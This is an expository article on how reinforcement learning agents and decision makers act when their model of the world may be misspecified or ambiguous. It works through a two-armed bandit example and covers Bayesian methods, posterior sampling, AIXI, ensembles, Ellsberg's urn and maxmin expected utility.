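# Model misspecification and ambiguity in reinforcement learning and decision making

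## Four ways an agent's model of the world can fall short

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent is anything that repeatedly picks an action, observes what follows and collects a reward, such as a chess program or a firm setting prices. Its environment is everything else that affects those observations and rewards. To choose well, the agent needs a model of the environment, which is a description that assigns probabilities to what will follow each action. Much of the theory assumes that the right model is among the candidates the agent started with, but in practice this assumption usually fails. Economists, statisticians and control engineers studied how to act on a model that might be wrong long before AI researchers did, and their answers still conflict.

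### Environments, policies and regret

The usual formal description of an environment is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from these parts:

- a finite set of states, with a probability for each of being the starting state;
- a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
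- a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each such move.

A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In general it maps the whole history so far to a probability for each action; a stationary policy depends on the current state alone. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$. With $R_t$ standing for the reward at step $t$, counted from 0, that is

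$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^{2}R_2+\cdots \,\big|\, \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi\big]$$

An agent that knows every transition probability and reward only has to compute the policy with the highest value, which standard algorithms do. A learning agent has to find out the probabilities while it acts.

With a single state, the process becomes a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each round the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the usual yardstick for this setting, the expected cumulative regret over $N$ rounds:

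$$\text{Regret}(N)=N\mu^{*}-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right]$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the mean reward of the best arm and $r_n$ is the reward in round $n$. Regret is the reward the agent loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. A good learner cannot avoid regret entirely, but it can keep regret growing more slowly than $N$, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### Beliefs, and how far they miss

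The agent's model class is the set of environments it considers possible. For a coin of unknown bias, the class might be all the numbers $\theta$ between 0 and 1, each standing for "heads comes up with probability $\theta$". A Bayesian agent spreads a prior probability over the class. After seeing data $y$ it reweights each model by how probable that model made the data:

$$\pi(\theta\mid y)=\frac{\pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)}{\int \pi(\theta')\,p(y\mid\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

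The result is the posterior, and $p(y\mid\theta)$ is the likelihood. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model class correctly specified if some member generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment is in the class.

Bayes' rule runs without complaint on a misspecified class; the posterior simply has nowhere right to go. Where it does go depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. For a true distribution $q$ and a model $q_\theta$ over outcomes $y$,

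$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\theta)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{q_\theta(y)}$$

This is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Swapping them generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate it with a fair coin and an agent that considers only the biases 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. For the fair coin the formula becomes $0.5\log(0.5/\theta)+0.5\log(0.5/(1-\theta))$, which in natural logarithms gives 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511 for the four candidates. The true bias of 0.5 is not among them, so the posterior settles on 0.6, which has the smallest value. This happens quickly. An agent that began with equal weights and saw 50 heads in 100 flips would favour 0.6 over 0.3 by about 800 to 1.

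### The two-arm example

A two-armed bandit can show how these problems differ. The safe arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the agent knows this. The uncertain arm gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, but the agent knows only that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.7. The uncertain arm's expected reward per round could therefore be up to 0.1 lower than the safe arm's or up to 0.2 higher. How the agent should act depends on why it does not know $p$.

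Suppose $p$ is one fixed number, such as 0.6, and the agent's class contains every fixed value in the interval. The agent then faces ordinary statistical uncertainty, which more data resolves. The observed frequency is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 pulls and about 0.01 after 2,500. But the agent has to pull the uncertain arm to get this data. If it always pulls the safe arm, it learns nothing about $p$ and loses 0.1 every round. Bandit algorithms avoid this through deliberate optimism. The best known, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds to each arm's average reward a margin that shrinks as that arm is pulled more, then pulls the arm with the highest total. An overrated arm gets pulled often, so its margin soon shrinks. For $k$ arms with rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy quotes a regret bound of $8\sqrt{kN\ln N}+3k$ over $N$ rounds. With two arms and a million rounds, this allows an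 average loss of about 0.04 a round, which tends to zero as $N$ grows.

If $p$ drifts while the agent assumes it is fixed, the model class is misspecified, because every model in it has a constant $p$. Suppose $p$ falls linearly from 0.7 to 0.4 over the first 3,000 rounds and stays there, and the agent always pulls whichever arm looks better. Its estimate follows the running average of its observations, because that is the constant that fits them best. The uncertain arm becomes the worse one at round 2,000, but the running average does not reach 0.5 until about round 4,500. By then the agent has lost about 200 units of reward compared with switching on time, and its posterior is narrower than ever, with a nominal margin of error below 0.01. It then switches to the safe arm and stops observing the uncertain one, so it would miss a recovery.

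More data of the same kind does not fix this problem. Jewson points out that a badly chosen prior loses its influence as the sample grows, but the effect of misspecification generally remains. More data can expose the misfit to an agent that checks for it, for example by comparing its first thousand pulls with its latest thousand. Updating within the model class includes no such check, and Esponda and Pouzo assume in their framework that agents never suspect their model is wrong.

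Drift is easy to add to a model once someone thinks of it, but in some settings widening the class of models may never be enough to include the truth. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes one such setting. Realizability requires the agent to be more expressive than its environment, which it can't be if the environment contains other agents as capable as itself. Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class $H$. A strategy that achieves low regret against everything in $H$ may not itself belong to $H$. If Bob plays a low-regret strategy outside $H$, Alice's assumption about him is false, however reasonable $H$ looked. The grain of truth problem is to find a class without this defect.

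A different difficulty arises when some unknown process sets $p$ anew every round, anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The agent's interval is correct in every round, but it doesn't determine where in the interval $p$ will fall, and the agent has no grounds for guessing. This is ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent can defend a range or set of probabilities but no single one. Kosoy and Pathak formalise it as a robust bandit. The learner pulls an arm, an adversary picks a distribution from the set that belongs to that arm, and the outcome is drawn at random from that distribution. (If such a set is closed and convex, it is called a credal set.) Regret also needs a different benchmark, since the uncertain arm no longer has a fixed mean reward, so they compare the learner with the best worst-case value of any arm. In the two-arm example this is 0.5, because the safe arm guarantees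 0.5 and the uncertain arm only 0.4.

Whether data can remove ambiguity depends on its source. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a box of marbles with unknown payoffs, where revealing what the blue marbles pay can turn some or all of the ambiguity into ordinary risk. Similarly, if $p$ is fixed but the agent has no defensible prior for it, the agent can learn its value from enough pulls. But if $p$ changes by an unknown process and 1,000 pulls have paid out 580 times, the agent knows only that $p$ averaged about 0.58 over those rounds. For round 1,001, it again knows only that $p$ lies in the interval. A Bayesian will object that the earlier rounds must be some evidence about the next one, and much of the disagreement between the schools is about whether the agent is entitled to that inference.

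Last, $p$ may depend on the agent's own policy. Let $q$ be the probability with which the policy pulls the uncertain arm, and let $p = 0.7 - 0.3q$. An agent that pulls the arm one round in ten sees a reward rate of 0.67. If it assumes this rate is fixed and switches to pulling the arm every time, the rate falls to 0.4, which is worse than the safe arm's. Here $p$ depends on the agent's policy, not on its past pulls. An arm that wore out with use would fit into an ordinary Markov decision process, with the wear as part of the state. In a policy-dependent environment, somebody or something has predicted what the agent will do and acted on that prediction before the pull. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions autonomous cars whose driving style human drivers come to anticipate, and recommendation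 systems whose users adapt to them. The pure case is Newcomb's problem in philosophy, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice.

Data gathered under one policy, however much there is, describes the world only under that policy. Data from several policies could reveal the line $p = 0.7 - 0.3q$ if the agent's class contains environments that vary with $q$. The usual classes in reinforcement learning do not, so in practice policy dependence is also a form of misspecification. It is still worth distinguishing because the true environment changes whenever the agent acts on what it has learned, whereas in ordinary misspecification it stays fixed or changes independently of the agent.

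### Where the distinctions come from

The oldest of these distinctions comes from the economist Frank Knight, who used it to explain why firms make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. Risks belong to groups of similar cases. An insurer who cannot predict which house will burn can estimate roughly how many will, and so can treat the losses as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has no such group to draw on, because his situation is too nearly unique. Knight thought the manufacturer still estimates the probabilities, and often also estimates how far to trust his first estimate. He even conceded that for a decision taken in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, a position close to that of later defenders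 of a single subjective probability.

Decision theorists built formal theories of the distinction between known and unknown probabilities after Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem of 1961, in which sensible people bet as though they held no single probability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent) divides uncertainty into three kinds. Under risk, the outcomes are unknown but their probabilities are known. Under ambiguity, the decision maker does not know how much weight to give each alternative model. Under misspecification, the models' own probabilities are flawed in unknown ways. In statistical terms, ambiguity is doubt about the prior and misspecification is doubt about the likelihood. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) credits this threefold scheme to a 2014 paper by Lars Peter Hansen and a 2016 paper by Hansen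 and Massimo Marinacci.

Economists use "ambiguity" in a narrower sense than the one needed for robust bandits. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) explains that a decision maker who faces ambiguity trusts that the truth is in her set of models and expects that enough of the right evidence would identify it, while one who fears misspecification lacks that trust. Evidence can in principle resolve ambiguity in this sense, which suits a fixed $p$ but not one that an unknown process resets each round. In the wider sense, which covers both cases, the agent has no grounds for a single probability, whether or not evidence might eventually supply them. The threefold scheme has no separate category for policy dependence, but Aryal and colleagues list it with statistical uncertainty, misspecification and Knightian uncertainty as a distinct source of difficulty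 for reinforcement learning.

### Five views of how to act

Five schools of thought offer such an agent a rule. A Bayesian agent averages expected reward over the models in its class, weighting each by its posterior probability, and takes the action with the highest average. On the worst-case view, the agent keeps a set of probabilities and picks the action whose lowest expected reward over that set is highest. In robust control, the agent treats its best-guess model as an approximation and guards against other models more strongly the closer they are to it statistically. In infra-Bayesianism, a recent theory that grew out of AI safety research, the agent learns constraints that the environment obeys, without a complete model of it, and acts on what those constraints guarantee. On the agnostic view, the agent gives up on finding a correct model and aims only to do nearly as well as the best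 policy in some comparison class.

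## The Bayesian view: average over the models

A Bayesian agent handles every kind of ignorance by putting a probability on whatever it does not know. In the two-arm example, it chooses its next pull by comparing its average value for $p$ with 0.5, whether $p$ is fixed but unknown or some unknown process resets it each round. Defenders of this rule cite an argument about coherent preferences, a theorem from statistics, and the power of evidence to outweigh a bad prior.

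### The case for a single probability

The statistician Leonard Savage published the argument about preferences in 1954. It concerns an agent that ranks acts, where an act assigns a result to every way the world might turn out. Savage listed conditions that a reasonable ranking should meet, and lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare begin with the two that matter most here. The ranking must be complete and transitive, so the agent can compare any two acts and its preferences never form a circle. It must also obey the sure-thing principle. For example, if two lottery tickets pay the same amount if it rains tomorrow and differ only if it stays dry, the agent's choice between them cannot depend on the amount they pay if it rains.

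Together with some further conditions, these imply that the agent has a utility function $u$ and a single probability distribution $P$ such that it ranks act $f$ at least as high as act $g$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already derived utilities from preferences for agents who are told the probabilities. Savage derived both utilities and probabilities from preferences, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) treats this as the justification for subjective priors in Bayesian statistics. In the two-arm example, if the safe arm's success rate is raised in small steps from 0.4 to 0.7, a coherent agent switches to that arm at some rate, say 0.55. It must then assign a 0.55 probability to success on the next pull of the uncertain arm in all its other bets too.

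The result shows only that the agent chooses as if it held the derived probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out, these need not be the agent's actual beliefs. They also need not be accurate, since an agent that is sure $p$ is 0.41 can satisfy every axiom when $p$ is 0.7. Other critics reject the sure-thing principle itself because of Ellsberg's urn examples.

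Abraham Wald's theorem starts from performance instead of preferences. A decision rule's risk at $\theta$ is its expected loss if $\theta$ is the true parameter. A rule is a Bayes solution if it has the lowest average risk under some prior. Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes solution, there is a Bayes solution with equal or lower risk at every $\theta$.

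A simpler version of the two-arm example shows how much this excludes. Let $p$ be either 0.4 or 0.7. The agent gets one free trial pull of the uncertain arm, then makes a single real choice. The loss is the expected reward the agent misses by choosing the worse arm.

| Rule | Expected loss if $p=0.4$ | Expected loss if $p=0.7$ | Prior weights on $p=0.4$ that make it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safe arm | 0 | 0.20 | above 0.78 |
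| Always choose the uncertain arm | 0.10 | 0 | below 0.50 |
| Choose the uncertain arm only after a success | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Choose the uncertain arm only after a failure | 0.06 | 0.14 | none |

Wald's theorem rules out the perverse rule in the bottom row, but not "always choose the safe arm", which ignores the trial pull. An agent worried about the worst case would choose this second rule, and in Wald's sense that agent is a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer averaging to caution. It also compares rules only at the values of $\theta$ that someone thought to list.

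The argument from evidence is more practical. If the true model is in the class, its likelihood after $n$ observations exceeds that of any distinguishable rival by a factor of about $e^{n\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the truth to the rival. If $p$ is 0.6 and the rival hypothesis is 0.5, the divergence is about 0.020 per pull. An agent that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the truth would typically need about 340 pulls to reach even odds.

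### Two priors over the same interval

The two-arm example gives the agent an interval for $p$ but no prior, so a Bayesian has to supply one. A uniform prior on $[0.4, 0.7]$ has a mean of 0.55, so the agent pulls the uncertain arm. A prior on the same interval with density proportional to $(0.7-p)^2$ puts more weight on low values. Its mean is 0.475, so with only one round to play, the agent pulls the safe arm. Nothing in the description of the problem favours one prior over the other. Even "spread the probability evenly" is ambiguous, because spreading it evenly over $1/p$, the average wait for a reward, gives a mean of about 0.52 instead of 0.55.

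If both agents see 600 successes in 1,000 pulls, their estimates are 0.600 and 0.595, and the disagreement no longer matters. But the pessimistic agent will collect that evidence only if pulling looks worthwhile under its prior. It does with 10,000 undiscounted rounds ahead, because testing the uncertain arm 400 times and then staying with whichever arm looks better gains about 120 units of reward on average under that prior, compared with never testing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent declines to pull. It would need four straight successes before its estimate rose above 0.5, it gives that run a chance of about 6%, and by then later rewards count for much less. It therefore learns nothing and faces the same choice with the same belief in the next round. If $p$ is really 0.7, it loses 0.2 a round forever, even though the truth is in its class and its prior never ruled the truth out.

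### Making the belief part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process generalizes that calculation, which weighed the reward of a pull against the value of what the pull would reveal. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, traces the idea to 1960s work on "dual control", in which a controller steers a system while learning about it. The construction replaces each state $s$ with a hyper-state $(s,b)$, where $b$ is the agent's current belief about the unknown parameters. In a racing-car example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), $b$ might be the agent's belief about how slippery the track is.

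The belief changes by Bayes' rule after each observation, so the agent can predict how each possible observation would change it. If the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s,b)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,V(s',b')\,\big]$$

Here $P_b$ is the transition probability averaged over the belief $b$, and $b'$ is the posterior after the agent sees the move from $s$ to $s'$. An informative action lets the agent choose better later, and the equation includes that benefit in the action's value, so the agent needs no separate bonus for exploring. A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected return under the prior. It usually earns less reward at first than the best policy for the true environment, because the agent still has to learn which environment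 it is in.

For a bandit, the agent can often solve this equation. In the two-arm example, the belief depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, so there are eleven possible beliefs after ten pulls. A process with 5 states and 2 actions needs 50 counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Each step can go ten ways (two actions and five next states), so there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. Many of these lead to the same counts, but as *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, the number of hyper-states still grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so large problems are infeasible to solve exactly.

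One shortcut is to average the models into one and plan as if the belief will never change, but this ignores the value of information and can lose a lot of reward. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) tested this shortcut on a small problem with two loops, one of which gives twice as much reward as the other. Over 1,000 steps, the averaging agent collected a mean total reward of 233, compared with 377 for an agent that sampled models from its posterior and 395 for the paper's own method, which rewards the agent for visiting places it is uncertain about. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes another approximation, which trains a neural network on many related tasks until it learns to infer which task it faces.

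### Thompson sampling and its guarantee

Sampling from the posterior, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, is the most widely studied alternative to exact planning. In the two-arm example, a Thompson-sampling agent draws a value of $p$ from its posterior each round and pulls the uncertain arm if the draw exceeds 0.5. The probability that it pulls that arm in the first round is 2/3 under the uniform prior and still about 30% under the pessimistic prior, so this agent soon collects the evidence that the discounted planner never sought.

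Malcolm Strens extended the method to decision processes in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave it one of the first regret guarantees for an algorithm not based on optimism. In each episode of fixed length the agent goes through four steps:

1. It draws one complete decision process from its posterior.
2. It computes the optimal policy for that process.
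3. It follows this policy for the whole episode.
4. It updates the posterior on what it observed.

Keeping one sampled model for a whole episode matters because reaching an unfamiliar part of the environment may take many consistent steps. An agent that drew a new model at every step would tend to wander back and forth. The method is not Bayes-optimal, and it is not designed to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. It explores only because its draws vary, without calculating the value of the information an observation would provide.

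For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of length $\tau$ and $T$ steps in total, Osband and colleagues proved that the expected regret is at most of order

$$\tau S\sqrt{A\,T\log(SAT)}$$

The average loss per step therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, reduced the factor $S$ to $\sqrt{S}$, but they proved this only for independent priors of a particular form. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that holds for every prior. For processes whose rules may vary from step to step within an episode, the bound is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ over $K$ episodes of length $H$, up to logarithmic factors. For large $K$, no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

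All these proofs use realizability at the same point. Regret compares the agent with the optimal policy for the true process $M^*$, which the agent does not know. Suppose, however, that nature drew $M^*$ from the agent's prior. Then, given the history, $M^*$ and the sampled process $M_k$ have the same distribution, so for any function $g$ of a process,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*)\mid \text{history}]=\mathbb{E}[g(M_k)\mid \text{history}]$$

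Let $g$ be the value of a process under its own optimal policy. We can then use the equation in the proof to replace the unknown optimal value of $M^*$ with that of $M_k$, which the agent has just computed. This leaves the gap between the chosen policy's value in $M_k$ and its value in $M^*$. The gap involves only situations the agent visits, so it closes as the agent collects data.

The assumption is stronger than assuming the process is in the class, because it makes the guarantee an average over the prior. For a particular process with prior probability $w$, the regret can be up to $1/w$ times the bound. For a process outside the class, the equation fails, no bound follows, and Thompson sampling can keep accumulating regret indefinitely.

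### Replies to the charge of misspecification

Bayesians know that their models are wrong, and they usually respond by enlarging the model class until the error no longer matters. Nonparametric models do this by putting a prior on whole functions. A Gaussian process, for example, assumes little more than that similar inputs give similar outputs. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) gives sublinear regret bounds for posterior sampling with Gaussian processes, even when the state space is unbounded.

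Widening the model class works very well when somebody has guessed the kind of error. In the earlier example, the agent assumed that a drifting arm was constant. It could also have considered a model, cruder than the true drift, in which $p$ may jump once, at round 2,000. That model is also false, but after 4,000 pulls the data favour it over every constant by something like $10^{25}$ to 1. With even a tiny prior weight on it, the agent would have noticed its error in time to avoid much of its loss.

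If nobody has guessed the error, one proposal is to reserve some probability, say 5%, for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed models is right. But updating that 5% by Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under the catch-all. If "anything might happen" means even odds on each pull, the catch-all makes the same predictions as the constant $p=0.5$, which is already in the class, so the drift gives it no advantage over that model. To detect drift, the catch-all would need a definite assumption, such as that recent pulls predict the next one better than old pulls do, and it would then be one more model in the class. Reserving probability can still prompt a designer to look for missing hypotheses, but it doesn't determine which action the agent should take.

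The most ambitious enlargement takes in every environment that a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that maximises expected discounted reward under the mixture

$$\xi=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu,\qquad w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment $\nu$. Simple environments get more weight, and none gets zero. Program length depends on the programming language, but for pure prediction this hardly matters: with deterministic sequences, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

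Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such protection exists once the agent acts. For any computable policy, they build an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. A suitable choice of language gives this environment nearly all the prior weight while leaving some for every other environment. In the two-arm example, suppose the policy is "always pull the safe arm". The agent expects about 0.5 a round if it follows the policy and, with their parameter $\varepsilon$ set to 0.01, less than 0.01 if it deviates, so it never deviates. No observation can then lower the weight of the constructed environment, because it looks exactly like an ordinary one as long as the agent follows the policy.

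A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a language. Leike and Hutter call their constructions unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural language have failed. The distortion is also small by one measure: with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, running ordinary programs in the rigged language takes at most 7 extra bits. Leike and Hutter also note that the Bayes-optimal policy does become optimal if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and its planning horizon grows without limit. Outside this case, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not of actions it never tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, but an agent that tests every possibility will eventually test something ruinous.

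AIXI does not completely escape misspecification either. Its class contains every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI's policy, so an environment that contains another AIXI generally lies outside the class. This is another instance of the grain of truth problem.

Tempering leaves the class alone and weakens the update. The agent raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

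$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta)^{\eta}$$

At $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta=0.1$ a thousand observations count as a hundred. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed SafeBayes, which learns $\eta$ from the data. They showed why it is needed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), using ordinary linear regression. Their model assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but the noise in their data varied. As the sample grew, the standard posterior moved towards ever more complicated models. SafeBayes tended to choose a small $\eta$ in such cases, with encouraging results.

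Tempering helps less with the drifting arm. At round 4,000 the untempered posterior is centred near 0.51 with a standard deviation of about 0.008. With $\eta=0.1$ the standard deviation is about 0.025, which better reflects the uncertainty, but the centre hardly moves even though $p$ is 0.4. An agent that pulls whichever arm looks better would therefore switch about as late as before. The wider posterior helps somewhat with Thompson sampling, because the agent tries both arms more often.

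### Ensembles in deep reinforcement learning

Designers cannot compute an exact posterior over a neural network with millions of weights, so they commonly use an ensemble instead. They train several networks from different random starting weights on the same or similar data, and treat the agent as uncertain where the networks disagree. *SOMBRL* (2025) adds this disagreement to the reward so that the agent seeks out what its model predicts poorly, and reports strong results on simulated control tasks with image inputs and on physical hardware.

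*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to train a language model from human preferences. In this kind of training, people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The Google DeepMind team gave the reward model an ensemble of 100 small networks. For each prompt, the language model, a Gemma with nine billion parameters, wrote sixteen responses, and the algorithm selected the pair for which the ensemble's predictions of the choice varied most. A larger model trained on human feedback simulated the choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method matched a standard method that had used 200,000. Uncertainty estimates account for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the new method also updated the language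 model as it collected choices, while the standard method collected all its responses from the language model as it was before this training. The team projects a thousandfold reduction at a million choices by extrapolating from fitted curves.

Plain ensembles did less well in other tests. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks on a toy problem with clusters of data. The networks agreed closely in the gaps between clusters, where they had no evidence. Thompson sampling with an ensemble explored one maze well but helped little in the other two exploration tasks. The team got more reliable results by specifying in advance how uncertainty should grow with distance from the data, which amounts to choosing a better prior. Ensemble members usually share an architecture and most of their data, so they can all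 make the same mistake, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

Designers also use ensembles to make agents cautious. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of records, cannot test an action that the records rarely contain. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the ensemble's spread of value estimates into a set of plausible values for each state and evaluates policies robustly over that set rather than by the ensemble's average.

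## The worst-case view: act on a set of probabilities

An agent that judges each policy by the worst of several plausible values does not obey Savage's sure-thing principle. The best-known argument for giving up that principle is Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem. Economists have since built theories in which the agent holds a set of probability distributions, and statisticians and philosophers arrived at similar sets for different reasons.

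### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor doesn't know. The bettor draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B, and most choose D over C. Suppose someone who makes both choices assigned probabilities $r$, $b$ and $y$ to the three colours. Choosing A over B would mean $r > b$. Choosing D over C would mean $b + y > r + y$, and therefore $b > r$. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. This is true however much the person values $100 or dislikes risk, because all four bets have the same two possible results.

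Choosing A and D violates the sure-thing principle. A and B both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, and C and D are the same two bets with $100 added on yellow. Under the principle, that common payment should not affect the choice, so a person who takes A should also take C. People who take A and D do so because they know the odds of those two bets.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Savage knew that his theory had no place for this kind of doubt. In 1957 he told the philosopher Karl Popper that he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision if he knew of one, "but I despair of finding one" (quoted by Hansen and Sargent). The most influential model of this kind comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989).

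In their setting, an act assigns to each state of the world a lottery with known odds, so the agent can mix acts. A half-and-half mixture of $f$ and $g$ gives, in every state, a fair coin toss between the lotteries that $f$ and $g$ give there. The counterpart of the sure-thing principle is an independence axiom, which requires that an agent who likes $f$ at least as much as $g$ still does so after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third act $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ is constant, meaning it gives the same lottery in every state.

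The urn example shows the reason for weakening the axiom. Someone who knows nothing about the split between black and yellow balls will find a bet on black as good as a bet on yellow. Mixing the yellow bet half-and-half with a bet on yellow leaves it unchanged, but mixing the black bet the same way gives a coin toss between black and yellow, which wins with probability $(b+y)/2 = 1/3$ whatever the split. A person who dislikes unknown odds will prefer this hedge to the plain yellow bet. Full independence forbids that preference, but the weaker axiom allows it because it covers only mixtures with constant lotteries, which cannot hedge anything.

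A further axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that hedging never hurts. If the agent is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, it likes every mixture of them at least as much as either. The remaining axioms are standard: the agent can rank all acts without going in circles, its preferences are continuous, and it never prefers an act that does worse in every state. Together these conditions hold exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that

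$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

This is the maxmin rule. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, its preferences determine $C$ uniquely.

The proof shows where the minimum comes from. An act can be written as a list $a$ of utilities, one for each state. Let $I(a)$ be the utility of the constant lottery that the agent finds as good as $a$. The weakened independence axiom implies that adding $k$ to every utility adds $k$ to $I$, and that doubling every utility doubles $I$. Uncertainty aversion then gives $I(a+b)\ge I(a)+I(b)$. For any function with these properties and any list $a$, there is a probability distribution whose expectation equals $I$ at $a$ and is at least $I$ at every other list. If $C$ is the set of all these distributions, $I(a)$ is the smallest expectation of $a$ over $C$. Under full independence, the inequality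 would be an equality and one distribution would be enough.

If $C$ contains every distribution with $r = 1/3$, the worst-case chances of winning bets A to D are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent makes the usual choices. A less pessimistic agent, whose set has $b$ ranging only from 0.30 to 0.37, makes the same choices.

A maxmin agent differs from a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior. In the two-arm example, both might value a pull of the uncertain arm at 0.4. Now suppose they are also offered a ticket that pays 1 if that arm fails. The Bayesian, who believes that $p = 0.4$, values the ticket at 0.6, while the maxmin agent values it at 0.3 because the worst case for the ticket is $p = 0.7$. The maxmin agent's two values sum to 0.7. Exactly one of the two bets will pay, so under any single probability the values would sum to 1. Hansen and Sargent accordingly treat the worst-case distribution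 as a tool for finding a robust decision. The agent need not believe this distribution, since it depends on the agent's utilities and options.

### The same sets in statistics and philosophy

The statistician Peter Walley reached sets of distributions by way of prices, in a book of 1991. His lower expectation of a gamble $X$ is the highest price at which the agent is willing to buy it:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}[X]=\min_{P\in C}\mathbb{E}_P[X]$$

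The upper expectation, which takes the maximum over the set instead of the minimum, is the lowest price at which the agent will sell. For a ticket that pays the uncertain arm's reward, the agent buys at prices up to 0.4, sells at prices from 0.7, and does neither in between. A Bayesian buys below a single price and sells above it. Walley's conditions for coherent prices are essentially the properties of $I$ in the proof above, so they lead to the same mathematical object.

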